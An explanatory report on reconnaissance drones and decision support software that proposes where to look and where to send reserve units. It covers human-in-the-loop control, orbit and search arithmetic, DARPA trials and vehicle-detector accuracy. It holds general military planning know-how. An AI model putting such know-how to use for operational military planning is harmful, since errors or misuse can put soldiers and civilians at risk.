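# Reconnaissance drones that recommend where to send forces, and the commander who decides

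## What such a system does and which decisions it touches

A reconnaissance drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries cameras, radar or radio receivers and sends what they pick up to people on the ground. Some types can loiter, staying in the air over or near one area to watch it for many hours at a time. Armed forces call this work intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting information about the enemy and the terrain and making sense of it. Software can turn that information into a proposal, for example to move a unit from one bridge to another.

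Such software is usually called a decision support system. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, defines these systems as computerized tools that help a person make a complex decision, either by presenting relevant information or by proposing options. Under this definition, the tool never makes the decision. A commander who does exactly what it proposes has still decided, though perhaps with little judgment if there were only thirty seconds to decide and no other information to use.

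### Three crossings and four reserve units

In an invented example, a commander has to hold three river crossings, North, Centre and South, without knowing which one the enemy will try to take. Four reserve units wait some way behind the river, and the commander is free to place them. One reconnaissance aircraft is always over each crossing. Since no aircraft can stay up indefinitely, several usually take turns. Air forces call each continuously filled watching station an orbit.

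The aircraft watch, and the one over North films trucks with bridging equipment on the far bank. Analysts and software use the video and other incoming information to estimate the size of the enemy force and how likely an attack at North has become. A program then calculates how the four units could best cover the three crossings. It needs own-force data, which is what a military knows about its own units' location, strength, ammunition, fuel, crews and readiness. Headquarters receives the result as a proposal, such as sending two units to North, one to Centre and one to South. The commander accepts, changes or rejects it. After the units move, the aircraft keep watching, partly to find out whether the trucks at North were a feint and partly because the enemy may have noticed the move and changed plans.

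Soldiers often describe such a cycle in four verbs: observe, orient, decide, act. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) recounts that the American officer John Boyd devised this "OODA loop" to explain decisions in air combat during the Korean War. US doctrine adopted the idea that success often depends on completing the loop faster and more accurately than the adversary. At the river, the watching and the estimate are part of observing and orienting, and the movement of the units is the act. The calculation and the proposal are part of deciding, and both happen before the commander has done anything.

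Drinkall draws the line here. TITAN, a US ground system that gathers and displays battlefield data, helps people observe and orient, while Thunderforge, a US project that uses large language models to draft plans, influences the decision itself. A map that shows trucks opposite North leaves the commander to work out a response, but a screen that shows "two, one, one" omits every other arrangement, and the commander has to think of the alternatives unaided. There is also older evidence that this difference matters. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a paper from the service's chief scientist, reviewed research on automation and concluded that people stay more aware of a situation when machines gather information or carry out tasks than when machines generate the options or pick among them. The gap is widest when the machine is not perfectly reliable.

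Boyd's loop also obscures the fact that speed is not always good. In its comments on Holland Michel's study, the ICRC notes that soldiers call deliberately slowing down "tactical patience", and that it is a recognized way to reduce civilian casualties.

### Where to look, where to send forces, what to strike

The screen in that headquarters could show several kinds of recommendation. A recommendation to take the aircraft off South for an hour and look at the road behind the bridging trucks is sensor tasking, which means deciding what the reconnaissance aircraft observe next. A recommendation to send two units to North is force allocation, which means deciding which units and capabilities go to which place or task, and when. A recommendation to fire on the trucks is targeting, which means choosing a person or object to attack.

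People easily confuse these because they all use the same video and the same program may display them all. The terms also overlap. Holland Michel's list of military uses has separate entries for detecting targets, developing plans and allocating resources, but it puts the pairing of weapons with targets under allocation. Air planners use the word similarly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the 72-hour cycle by which US forces plan a day of air missions. Between 60 and 36 hours before the aircraft fly, staff develop and rank the targets. Between 48 and 18 hours before, they match weapons and aircraft to those targets and spread the available aircraft over the planned missions. "Allocation" in this cycle means dividing aircraft among targets that somebody has already picked, whereas at the river it means placing units when nobody has picked a target and perhaps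 nobody ever will.

Force allocation does much to determine who later comes under fire, although it involves no firing itself, unlike targeting. Suppose the commander sends three units to North, one to Centre and none to South. If the attack then comes at South, the soldiers and villagers there face it without a reserve. Meanwhile, the presence of three units near the villagers at North gives the enemy a reason to shell the area. If those units have brought weapons that scatter fragments over a wide area, those are also the weapons available when someone later has to decide whether to fire near houses.

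Holland Michel gives a similar example, in which a planning tool causes a force to deploy a high-fragmentation weapon against a target near civilians, even though the tool played no direct part in the decision to launch the attack. Mapping errors can also affect later decisions. If a digital map puts a civilian building in the wrong place, all later analysis and planning for that area may be wrong too. Sensor tasking matters for a related reason, because moving an aircraft away from South removes the chance to see who is there. An allocation is still not equivalent to a strike, since a column of trucks, unlike a shell, can turn round. But a review that starts only when somebody proposes a target starts late, after these earlier decisions have been made.

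The word "loiter" causes a separate muddle. A loitering munition also circles over an area and looks for something, but it is a weapon, and it destroys itself in the attack. Russia's V2U, which it deployed in February 2025, is an example. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and its onboard sensors and software reportedly let it find, select and attack targets with no operator involved, even where jamming or distance rules out radio control. The aircraft over the three crossings send back pictures and attack nothing. (Some long-endurance aircraft carry both cameras and missiles. For those, what counts is the job they are doing at the time.)

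The best-known official definitions in this field concern weapons, so they fit the reconnaissance case badly. The US rules on autonomy in weapons are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the main terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets on its own, but an operator can override it. These definitions depend entirely on who selects the target, so they have no category for a program that proposes moving two units to North.

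### Who decides in a headquarters

Commanders hold the authority, but their staffs do most of the preparation. Staffs were giving commanders recommendations, some of them bad, long before software did. The US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned describes staff officers who seek out information in their own fields, assess how it affects the possible plans and use it in their recommendations. It also warns that when a staff does not know the procedure well, early errors cause more and more trouble as planning continues.

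Commander's intent is the commander's short statement of the purpose of an operation and the result wanted. At the river, it might be to stop any crossing until relief arrives, whatever the losses, or to delay the enemy for a day while keeping the four units fit for an attack of their own. The sensible places to send the reserve would differ between the two, even though the drones' video would be identical. Intent also guides what subordinates do after the orders go out. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0*, in its 2012 edition (since replaced), describes a style of command in which subordinates use their own initiative within the commander's intent. The leader of a unit on the road to North may therefore have good reason to stop short of it, and if that happens, a program that treats the move as finished will be wrong about where the unit is.

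A course of action is one possible plan for reaching the commander's aim, to be compared with others. "Two, one, one" is a course of action. Another would put one unit at each crossing and keep the fourth on the road behind Centre, ready to go either way. Real courses of action are much bigger, and Holland Michel notes that even fairly routine ones may contain hundreds of separate steps. Software can help by writing them, or by comparing how long each plan that people have written would take, what it would use up, and how many people would probably die.

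Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe six functions of an AI-based decision support system. It takes in many kinds of data, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that follow a decision, shares its stored data with others, and connects directly to existing military systems. Because of the second function, the same system can look very different to different users. A supply planner would see which reserve unit is about to run short of ammunition, while an air defender would see what is flying towards the river and which unit could intercept it.

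Such a system can also replace the argument that staff officers used to have. An intelligence officer might have said that the trucks at North were bait, and a supply officer that the nearest reserve unit had half its fuel. Holland Michel worries that a complex system merges these separate judgements into a single output, which one person must approve or refuse as a whole. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University lists "What will the enemy do?" among the questions nobody can answer with full certainty, and concludes that human judgement is still required when commanders use these tools.

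### In, on and out of the loop

The standard phrases for human control also come from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can select targets and attack while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it can select targets and attack without any human input.

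The phrases apply to troop movements with small changes. If the commander at the river is in the loop, no unit moves until the commander approves. If the commander is on the loop, orders go out unless the commander stops them. If the commander is out of the loop, orders go out and nobody is in a position to stop them. Being on the loop gives less control than it sounds, because a commander who cancels the move to North after half an hour still has to bring the reserve unit back from half an hour's drive away.

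One system can sit in several of these positions at once. *Autonomous Horizons* sets out a scale for individual functions. It starts with a human doing everything, then moves to software that carries out human instructions, software that merges information from different sensors, and software that ranks options. The last two levels are supervisory control, which is the paper's term for a human on the loop, and full autonomy. Its example of full autonomy is a system already flying on F-16 fighters in 2015, which takes the controls at the last possible instant to avoid hitting the ground, levels the wings and hands the aircraft back. At the river, the autopilot might fly the aircraft without human input, the cameras might turn towards movement unless an operator objects, and the reserve might stay put until the commander approves. An outsider therefore learns very little from hearing that "there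 is a human in the loop" without also hearing which decision is meant.

Having a human involved doesn't show how carefully that person checks the system's output. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with an operator on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the operator might as well be absent. Even when approval is required, a tired officer may accept every proposal out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine missed. A single approval can also trigger several actions. In the US Army's version of Maven Smart System, for instance, once a human approves, the software automatically passes target information and fire orders to the artillery units.

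### Where the software runs

In the three-crossings case, no single aircraft could produce the recommendation, so "the drone recommends" is shorthand. The aircraft over North cannot see South and has no record of the reserve's fuel. Software on board might pick out vehicles in the video, and a program at a ground station might combine the feeds from all three aircraft. The allocation requires the enemy picture and the own-force data together, and they would most naturally be combined at a headquarters. This is true whether or not a pilot steers the aircraft by hand, because remote control and autonomy are separate, as the U.S. Air Force paper stresses, and a vehicle can have one, both or neither.

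Where the software is used affects who can check it. Holland Michel describes a trend towards decision support "at the edge", further down the chain of command and in devices such as weapon sights and augmented reality headsets. People there tend to have less time to assess an output and less knowledge of the wider context. A headquarters has more of both, but it may lack the data. In the two military processes that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined, ammunition resupply and the planning of air missions, the main obstacle was getting access to data, not writing software. Much of the data a program would need sits with individual units, in slides and home-made spreadsheets, and the Army's regular reports on fuel and ammunition have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A recommendation to send two units to North could therefore rest on live video of the enemy and a fuel figure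 that was already wrong when entered.

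## Keeping aircraft over a position and choosing where they look

A force can get live video of North at three in the morning only if someone sent an aircraft there the previous evening and has another on its way. This need for aircraft limits how many places a force can watch, and the more places need them, the more it matters who decides where the aircraft go.

### How many aircraft one orbit takes

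An aircraft that can fly for 20 hours can't watch for 20 hours. If its base is three hours' flight from the crossing, six of those hours go on the journey out and back, and 14 remain for watching. Back at base, the ground crew might need six hours to refuel, inspect and repair it. A full cycle therefore lasts 26 hours, of which the aircraft spends 14 on station. Dividing one by the other gives the number of aircraft for one orbit:

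aircraft per orbit = (endurance + turnaround) / (endurance − transit out and back), rounded up

Here that is 26/14, or about 1.86, so two aircraft.

The relief also has to take off well before the first aircraft leaves its station. Fear of Landing's *Greg Bagwell on Scheduling a Combat Air Patrol* gives the example of the P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft that can spend four hours on station after flying about two hours to get there. The second P-8 must launch when the first still has two hours left on station. At North, the relief leaves base 11 hours after the first aircraft arrives.

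Two aircraft leave little slack, because together they supply 28 hours of watching every 26 hours. The orbit needs a third aircraft if repairs stretch the turnaround from six hours to nine, or if a detour adds an hour to each leg, because the number required then rises to 26/12. Distance has the largest effect. If the base is ten hours away, no number of aircraft is enough, because each would have to turn back on arrival.

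Aircraft also break down. If each one is fit to fly 80% of the time, the requirement per orbit rises from 1.86 to 2.32 aircraft, which again rounds up to three. North, Centre and South would need nine aircraft if each kept its own, but only seven if they shared a pool. Seven is enough only on average, so two breakdowns on the same night could still leave a crossing unwatched.

The force also has to replace aircraft it loses. Filling one orbit in 14-hour stints takes about 51 flights in 30 days, so if one flight in 50 ends with the aircraft destroyed, each orbit needs roughly one replacement a month.

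Real fleets have needed more aircraft than the formula suggests. Magwood, Freeman and colleagues (2009), in *The Potential Value Added from the Employment of the Heterogeneous Airborne Reconnaissance*, reported that the US Air Force and Air National Guard deployed 78 MQ-1 Predators and 19 larger MQ-9 Reapers to maintain 39 round-the-clock patrols overseas, or about two and a half aircraft per patrol. The average Predator flight then lasted 20 to 22 hours. The high-altitude RQ-4 Global Hawk needed three aircraft for a single patrol.

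The same arithmetic applies, in minutes rather than hours, to the small battery-powered drones that both armies in Ukraine fly over the front. Suppose a quadcopter can fly for 40 minutes, including five to reach its position and five to return, and then needs five more for a battery change. Dividing the 45-minute cycle by the 30 minutes in position gives 1.5, so two quadcopters can keep a continuous watch. If a battery takes an hour to recharge, they need four batteries between them. Small drones cost little to launch, but keeping one in position is laborious because the crew has to make 48 flights a day. At a loss rate of one flight in 50, the crew would lose a drone almost daily.

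Software can do some of that work. In tests with three quadcopters, a program kept the video running by launching a standby drone whenever the battery of the one in flight fell to a set level. This method still requires spare drones. In a simulated perimeter patrol with three drones per station and a 2.5% risk of battery failure, the drones reached 92.6% of their sectors on time.

### People and bandwidth

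An orbit takes far more people than aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* put the requirement at about 170 people for one Predator or Reaper patrol and around 260 for one Global Hawk patrol, including some 160 imagery analysts. An Air Force spokesman attributed the difference to the much greater volume of information the Global Hawk collects. The magazine's later article on autonomous aircraft gave a figure of some 200 people for a single remotely piloted orbit, which also needs a continuous high-bandwidth link. At 170 to 200 people per orbit, watching three river crossings to inform a decision about four reserve units would occupy 500 to 600 people.

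*Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Air Force had not met its staffing goals for drone pilots and sensor operators. Drones also collect more video than the available analysts can watch. Scheidt (2012), in *Organic Persistent Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, cites a US official's projection that studying all the footage from drones and other airborne systems would take 16,000 analysts.

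Magwood and colleagues describe how crews in the United States flew Predators over Iraq and Afghanistan by satellite, with a delay of about two seconds. The delay was acceptable for circling but not for landing, so a second crew near the runway handled take-off and landing.

More autonomy could cut the number of people at the controls. It would do less to cut the number of analysts, who are the larger part of the Global Hawk figure, unless software also took over some of the watching.

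### Searching an area with one aircraft

Watching a crossing means keeping a camera on a known place. If the bridging trucks drive off into the woods behind North, the aircraft has to search for them, and being overhead no longer guarantees seeing them. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who worked on the hunt for submarines for the US Navy in the Second World War, gave the standard formula for a search along a random path:

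P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

P is the probability of detecting the object at least once. W is the sweep width, the width of the strip of ground that the sensor effectively searches as the aircraft passes. The aircraft searches an area of size A at speed v for time t. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

An aircraft with a sweep width of 0.5 km and a speed of 60 km/h sweeps 30 km² in an hour, which is half of a 60 km² search area. If it flew in strips with no gaps or overlaps and missed nothing within them, it would finish in two hours and be certain to find trucks that stayed put. Koopman's aircraft wanders instead, so it searches some ground more than once. In each short interval it covers a small fraction of the area, and the chance that it has missed the trucks so far shrinks by the same fraction. Compounding these reductions produces the exponential.

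The result is a 39% chance of detection after one hour, 63% after two and 86% after four. The first hour adds 39 percentage points and the fourth only 9, so the case for moving the aircraft to another job is much stronger after three hours than after one. The value of looking longer also depends on what the commander would do with the answer.

An hour without a sighting is also weak evidence that the woods are empty, since 61% of the time the aircraft would miss trucks that are there. Sending a second aircraft for that hour raises the chance of detection to 63%, as does doubling the time.

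These figures assume that the trucks are equally likely to be anywhere in the area, that they stay inside it, and that each pass has an independent chance of detecting them. The last assumption fails when the trucks are well camouflaged, because whatever hides a truck on the first pass probably hides it on the fifth. A planned search should do better than the random formula predicts but, with imperfect sensors, worse than the perfect strips.

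### Sharing aircraft among competing requests

A program that handles sensor tasking needs a list of requests that specify where to look, for how long, by when and with what kind of sensor. It also needs a list of the aircraft, with their positions, remaining fuel, sensors and landing sites. Finally, it needs an order of priority and the airspace rules, so that it doesn't send two aircraft through the same piece of sky.

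Sending the nearest aircraft to each request in turn can cause long waits when several requests arrive together. Suppose aircraft 1 is five minutes from Centre and six from South, while aircraft 2 is eight minutes from Centre and 40 from South. If the program handles Centre first and sends the nearest aircraft, South waits 40 minutes. If it handles both requests together, it sends aircraft 2 to Centre and aircraft 1 to South, and the longest wait is eight minutes. *Maintaining Situation Awareness with Autonomous Airborne Observation Platforms* (Freed and Fitzgerald, 2005) describes a NASA and US Army project that developed optimization methods for this kind of problem, with few aircraft and many separate sites to observe.

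Software can also let one flight serve several people. Magwood and colleagues found that each tasking had one user and that aircraft wasted much of their time flying between jobs. A program that holds everyone's requests can detect when an aircraft on its way to North will pass over a road that a supply officer wants checked.

When users' requests can't be combined, one user doesn't get what they asked for. The US Army and Air Force disagreed for years about who should choose between such requests. According to Magwood and colleagues, the Air Force favoured central control and argued that the Army's method would leave aircraft idle. Army commanders feared that their missions would get "short shrift" and that approval would come too slowly. Moving an Air Force Predator from one major command in Iraq to another required approval from both the corps headquarters and the air operations centre.

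An automatic priority list settles this dispute in advance. If the list puts troops under fire first, shooting at Centre will pull the aircraft away from South even if South matters more that night. An enemy who worked out the rule could start a small fight at Centre to draw the aircraft away. The commander at the river should therefore treat the priority list as part of the plan and change it when the plan changes.

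Diverting an aircraft has drawbacks even when the new request is more urgent. US tactical guidance that Magwood and colleagues cite warns that re-tasking can spoil the original mission and still bring back incomplete information from the new one, because each gets less time. A program that counts only completed requests would not account for these drawbacks.

### The DARPA programmes and the IDA assessment

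The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, tried to automate the process for small units in towns. Its system was called HURT, for Heterogeneous Urban Reconnaissance, Surveillance and Target Acquisition Team. Robinson's *Air Vehicles Deliver Warrior Data* describes a two-week trial with US Marines in the Californian desert in October 2006. Four small drones each flew two sorties a day over a 4 km by 4 km area. Marines tapped a touchscreen to request a view of a route or building, and the software ranked the requests, picked a drone and returned the video. It also modelled each drone's endurance so that it could send a replacement before a battery ran out.

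The programme manager, Michael Pagels, said that the drone's operator always remained in the loop. In Robinson's account, the system notified the operator when a drone was returning for a new battery and offered a choice between automatic and manual landing, but the operator did not necessarily have a choice about whether the drone left its position. A coordinator could override the software, but first had to specify the airspace for manual flight, because the software might be flying other drones there. Pagels also said that the Marines needed no formal training. Robinson gives no figures for how many requests the system met, or how fast, so the trial is better evidence that the parts worked together than that the Marines saw more.

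DARPA then pursued the same idea with larger aircraft in the Heterogeneous Airborne Reconnaissance Team (HART). Aircraft owners could opt in and authorize automatic re-tasking for a set list of situations, such as a medical evacuation or troops in contact with the enemy. A control centre would collect requests from handheld devices, rank them, clear the airspace and pass instructions to the aircraft's existing controls. Owners would thus give their approval once, when they opted in, and it would cover diversions nobody had yet thought of.

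The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government, assessed what HART might add. Soldiers reported that re-tasking an aircraft took 10 to 15 minutes, and IDA concluded that HART could shorten this. Magwood and colleagues then simulated three brigade operations, running each case 1,000 times. When an incident occurred, the model sent the nearest aircraft with enough fuel, followed by another if the first had to leave early. They measured the probability of observing the incident without a gap throughout the required time.

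The model represented HART only by shortening the delay before the aircraft could move, from 15–60 minutes to 5. In the case below, enemy contacts occurred simultaneously in a 25 km by 20 km area. Four aircraft were in the air, but their owners did not always release all of them.

| Delay before re-tasking | All four available | Three available | Two available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes (HART) | 90.6% | 86.5% | 72.4% |
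| 15 minutes | 88.6% | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| 25 minutes | 86.9% | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 30 minutes | 86.2% | 79.3% | 63.7% |
| 60 minutes | 80.5% | 71.1% | 55.9% |

HART adds between two and just over four percentage points compared with a 15-minute delay, which is at the upper end of what soldiers reported. The number of available aircraft matters much more, since four aircraft with an hour's delay do better than two with HART. Reducing reliability from 100% to 95% also lowers the score by 7.7 points in both the four-aircraft and two-aircraft HART cases, which is more than HART gains over a 15-minute delay. When contacts came one at a time, nearly every arrangement scored above 90%.

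Magwood and colleagues called the advantage slight, and noted that it grew when incidents coincided and few aircraft were free. They assumed that HART would meet its technical goals, and they did not watch its test flights. They based the delays on anecdotal reports, and a headquarters with slower approvals would gain more. Still, the table suggests that persuading units to share their aircraft may help more than a faster program for assigning them. HART's opt-in scheme might also have helped persuade them, but the simulation did not test whether owners would agree.

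### Vehicles that divide the work among themselves

HURT and HART both relied on a central coordinator. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built a system without one, called Organic Persistent Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (OPISR). Each vehicle carries its own processor and radio and stores its own information about the area. Whenever two vehicles can communicate, they exchange this information.

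The vehicles choose where to go by a method called potential fields. Software assigns an imaginary attraction to things that need to be looked at, such as an unsearched wood, and a repulsion to obstacles or forbidden areas. It adds these forces at the vehicle's position and steers in the direction of the strongest pull. In the simple version, a vehicle can get stuck where the forces cancel out, or swing back and forth. The laboratory therefore made the fields change over time and in response to the vehicle's own presence.

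Only a human can set the overall goals in OPISR. When users compete, the software weighs each user's authority and the importance the user assigned to the request. A direct command from an authorized operator always overrides the vehicle's own choice. That rule is clear enough for one aircraft and one operator, but when several users compete, rank is a crude guide to whose need is greater. A colonel's routine request might compete with a sergeant's urgent one, and the sergeant has an incentive to mark everything as urgent.

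In September 2011, the laboratory demonstrated OPISR with ten vehicles, three unattended ground sensors and three people standing in for soldiers, two on land and one on the water. The vehicles included aircraft, boats, a ground vehicle and an underwater vehicle, and they looked for people, vehicles and mine-like objects. Scheidt says that OPISR significantly reduces the time needed to get information to frontline troops, but the article gives no times and no comparison with ordinary operators. The demonstration showed that quite different machines could share tasks without a central controller.

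In 1999, the US Army reported that teams of crewed and uncrewed systems cut the average time for a tactical reconnaissance mission by 10% and identified 15% more targets. Reports of high-payoff targets, meaning those whose loss would most help the Army's plan, rose by 20%, and answers to the commander's critical questions rose by 30%. These figures are for teams working without constraints, so they are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. They also measure the benefit of using these teams, not of using software to assign them.

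A later prototype called Deliberate and Dynamic ISR Management did target the paperwork. Officials said it cut the total request cycle for reconnaissance aircraft by an average of 85% in a demonstration with the Air National Guard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. IDA's simulation suggests that cutting the waiting time by that much may improve what the aircraft see by far less.

### Resolute Sentry and recent demonstrations

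The US Air Force's current effort is Resolute Sentry, which an official video, *Resolute Sentry* (Jones, 2025), describes as software to optimize ISR missions, help aircraft survive and carry out missions autonomously. Its programme manager, Eric Reed, told Osborn (2025) that the software combines data from several sources into one picture and replans missions "in seconds rather than minutes". The pilot gets a single screen for responding to sudden threats. The programme also aims to detect, recognize and track targets autonomously, with the first software due in 2026, according to *Air Force eyes intelligence, surveillance, and reconnaissance (ISR) software using open-systems standards* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025). None of these accounts includes a test result, so the replanning speed is still a goal.

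Companies have shown similar functions in flight. DroneXL (2026) describes a Lockheed Martin demonstration in which a drone called Stalker developed a simulated fuel problem. The software prepared alternatives and the operator selected one. Airforce Technology reports that the software then gave the mission to a second drone, an Alta X, and sent the Stalker home. In 2006, HURT could already replace a drone that was running low on power. The newer demonstration stands out because the operator chose among options before the handover.

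NextGen Defense describes software that goes further towards deciding where to look. An MQ-20 Avenger patrolled in California while its operators sat in Virginia. Their command software used data from land and space sensors to spot a possible target beyond the line of sight, alerted them and recommended a reconnaissance mission to keep watching it. At the river, similar software might propose sending the aircraft that is watching South to look at something it had not seen itself. The proposal would be only as reliable as the distant sensor's report, but a wrong one wastes an hour of flying and leaves a gap in coverage at South, which is usually a smaller mistake than wrongly moving a reserve unit.

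### Missiles, jamming and weather

Long endurance was easiest to use where nobody could shoot at the aircraft. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared three uncrewed aircraft types with six crewed types on similar missions. The uncrewed aircraft flew about twice as many hours a year because their flights were longer, but a considerably higher proportion of them were destroyed.

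The 2026 war with Iran has made the problem much clearer. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 US aircraft reported lost or damaged between 28 February and early October. Forty-nine were uncrewed: 45 Reapers, three MQ-1s and one high-altitude MQ-4C Triton. The Reapers equaled 25% of the US stockpile, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US lost 45 Reaper drones during Iran war, equaling 25% of stockpile*. At the 2009 ratio of two and a half aircraft per patrol, 45 Reapers would have been enough for 18 continuous patrols.

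The Air Force can't simply order more Reapers. ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026) reports that the manufacturer closed the production line in 2025, and that the Reaper's designers expected it to operate where the United States controlled the air. The final batch cost about $16 million per aircraft. Reapers also carried out many strikes in the war, so these losses don't measure the risk of reconnaissance alone. But an aircraft that circles one place for 14 hours gives an air defence crew plenty of time to find it.

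A commander can respond by moving the orbit back, which makes the view worse, or by flying higher. Flying higher protects the aircraft from guns and most shoulder-launched missiles, but larger missiles can still reach it. A longer route around the danger protects the aircraft in transit, but as the orbit arithmetic shows, an extra hour on each leg may require another aircraft.

Bad weather affects both formulas. Headwinds lengthen the journey and use up fuel, while cloud and rain can narrow a camera's sweep width. In the search behind North, halving the sweep width to 0.25 km cuts the chance of detection after one hour from 39% to 22%. Reaching a 63% chance then takes four hours, compared with two in clear air. Radar can work through cloud, but it may not show enough detail to distinguish a bridging truck from another large vehicle.

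Jamming can end an aircraft's watch without damaging the aircraft. When a conventional remotely piloted aircraft loses its link, it follows instructions its crew loaded beforehand. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the example of flying a triangular pattern until fuel runs low and then returning to base. HURT similarly stored landing points and places to go if communication failed. An OPISR vehicle has more freedom. It continues the tasks it already has, and it can coordinate with another vehicle it detects with its own sensors even when their radios fail. It might therefore keep searching the woods when a Predator would only be circling.

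Headquarters still learns nothing from that search until a link returns, and its last picture gets older in the meantime. When a connection is too short or weak to send everything, OPISR normally sends conclusions first, such as the position of a target, then details such as where and when the sensor collected the data, and raw images last. The commander may therefore have a marker for trucks at North, and a reason to move two units, before anyone at headquarters has an image to confirm that they are trucks.

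## From video to an estimate of what the enemy is doing

Software produces a map marker labelled "bridging trucks, North" in several steps. It finds an object in a video frame and names its type, follows it from frame to frame, merges the result with reports from other sensors, and adds up what is there. Analysts can estimate what the enemy intends only after these steps. Each step uses the output of the one before, so if the software misses a truck in the first step, the truck is absent from all the later ones, and the map doesn't show that anything is missing.

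### Finding and naming vehicles

A detector takes in one frame and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, which its developers or users choose. Lowering the threshold brings in more real trucks, along with more sheds and bushes. Two measures describe the result:

precision = correct detections / all detections

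recall = correct detections / all objects really there

A detector with high precision and low recall is usually right when it reports a truck, but it overlooks many.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, tested three cameras on a drone. One recorded heat, one recorded the polarization of reflected light, and one divided near-infrared light into 25 narrow bands. The drone filmed camouflaged tanks, missile vehicles and jeeps, some of them plastic dummies. Each vehicle filled less than 1/3,000 of the image. Each camera alone had a precision of 87% to 92% but a recall of only 52% to 62%. Combining all three raised recall to 70%, with a precision of 90%. The software still missed 30% of the vehicles, even though the training and test images came from the same collection.

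Combining the cameras helped because they failed for different reasons. The infrared camera missed a metal tank, since metal gives off little heat radiation and reflects much of what reaches it. The multispectral camera led the software to mistake vegetation for plastic vehicles. By default, the software accepted a vehicle if detections from at least two cameras matched, or if a single camera's detection scored above 0.75.

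Precision also depends on how much empty ground the drone films. At the combined rates, 100 vehicles produce about 70 correct detections and 8 false ones. If the drone filmed ten times as much ground with the same 100 vehicles on it, and false detections grew in proportion, there would be about 80 of them. Precision would fall to 47%, so more than half the markers on the map would be wrong.

Identifying a vehicle's type can be harder than finding the vehicle. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. The team, mostly from the Dutch research organization TNO, then tested it on ground-level close-ups of camouflaged vehicles. Although the vehicles were generally easy to see, the detector's score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100, because camouflage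 obscured the details that distinguish similar types. This matters at North because if the software labels the bridging trucks as ordinary lorries, the later steps will receive the correct number of vehicles but no sign of a crossing.

The confidence score is only useful if the detector is calibrated, meaning its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 should be correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new settings, warns that calibration often fails in unfamiliar conditions, where scores can be too high or too low. Developers can sometimes correct the scores afterwards. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a fog test in which this correction worked, but the detector still located objects less accurately. It also concludes, from research on road scenes, that changed conditions hurt detectors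 mainly by causing them to miss objects. Correcting the scores does not recover them.

### Fog, night and unfamiliar terrain

Researchers usually report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall across many thresholds and is higher when the detector's boxes fit tightly around objects. It is useful for comparing results on similar images, but a score of 35 doesn't mean a detector finds 35% of the vehicles.

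*LiG-DETR* (2026) tested how well detectors work when the weather differs from that in their training images. It compared 14 detectors trained only on drone images taken under cloudy skies, and the table below gives the results for the best of them. The objects were everyday ones, such as pedestrians, cars and bicycles. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) did a similar test with infrared images, training a detector on three collections of drone images and trying it on two others, one quite similar and one from a drone flying only 5 to 20 metres up.

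| Test | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *LiG-DETR*: colour images from drones | 34.8 (cloud) | 30.2 (dusk), 28.4 (sun), 26.7 (fog), 22.0 (night) |
| Eker and colleagues: infrared images from drones | 63.3 | 50.8 (similar collection), 25.6 (low-flying drone) |
| Stein and colleagues: vehicle types from the ground | 86.6 (no camouflage) | 56.8 (camouflage) |

The rows use different images and tasks, so only the drop within each row is meaningful. In the colour test, performance dropped most for small objects, from 23.6 under cloud to 9.7 at night. The detector also did worse in sunshine than at dusk, so conditions in which people see well don't necessarily suit the software.

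New terrain and viewpoints cause similar trouble. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in road networks, vehicle types and camera angles among the reasons detectors trained in one region fail in another. Detectors trained on ordinary photographs also do worse on aerial images. According to *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), two well-known detectors lost 30% and 50% of their performance when applied to them. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) gives one reason, which is that such models recognize cars by side features like wheels, and the roof and body hide these from a camera directly above. It also found that performance dropped sharply from one aerial collection to the next, so a detector that scores well on one may do poorly on another.

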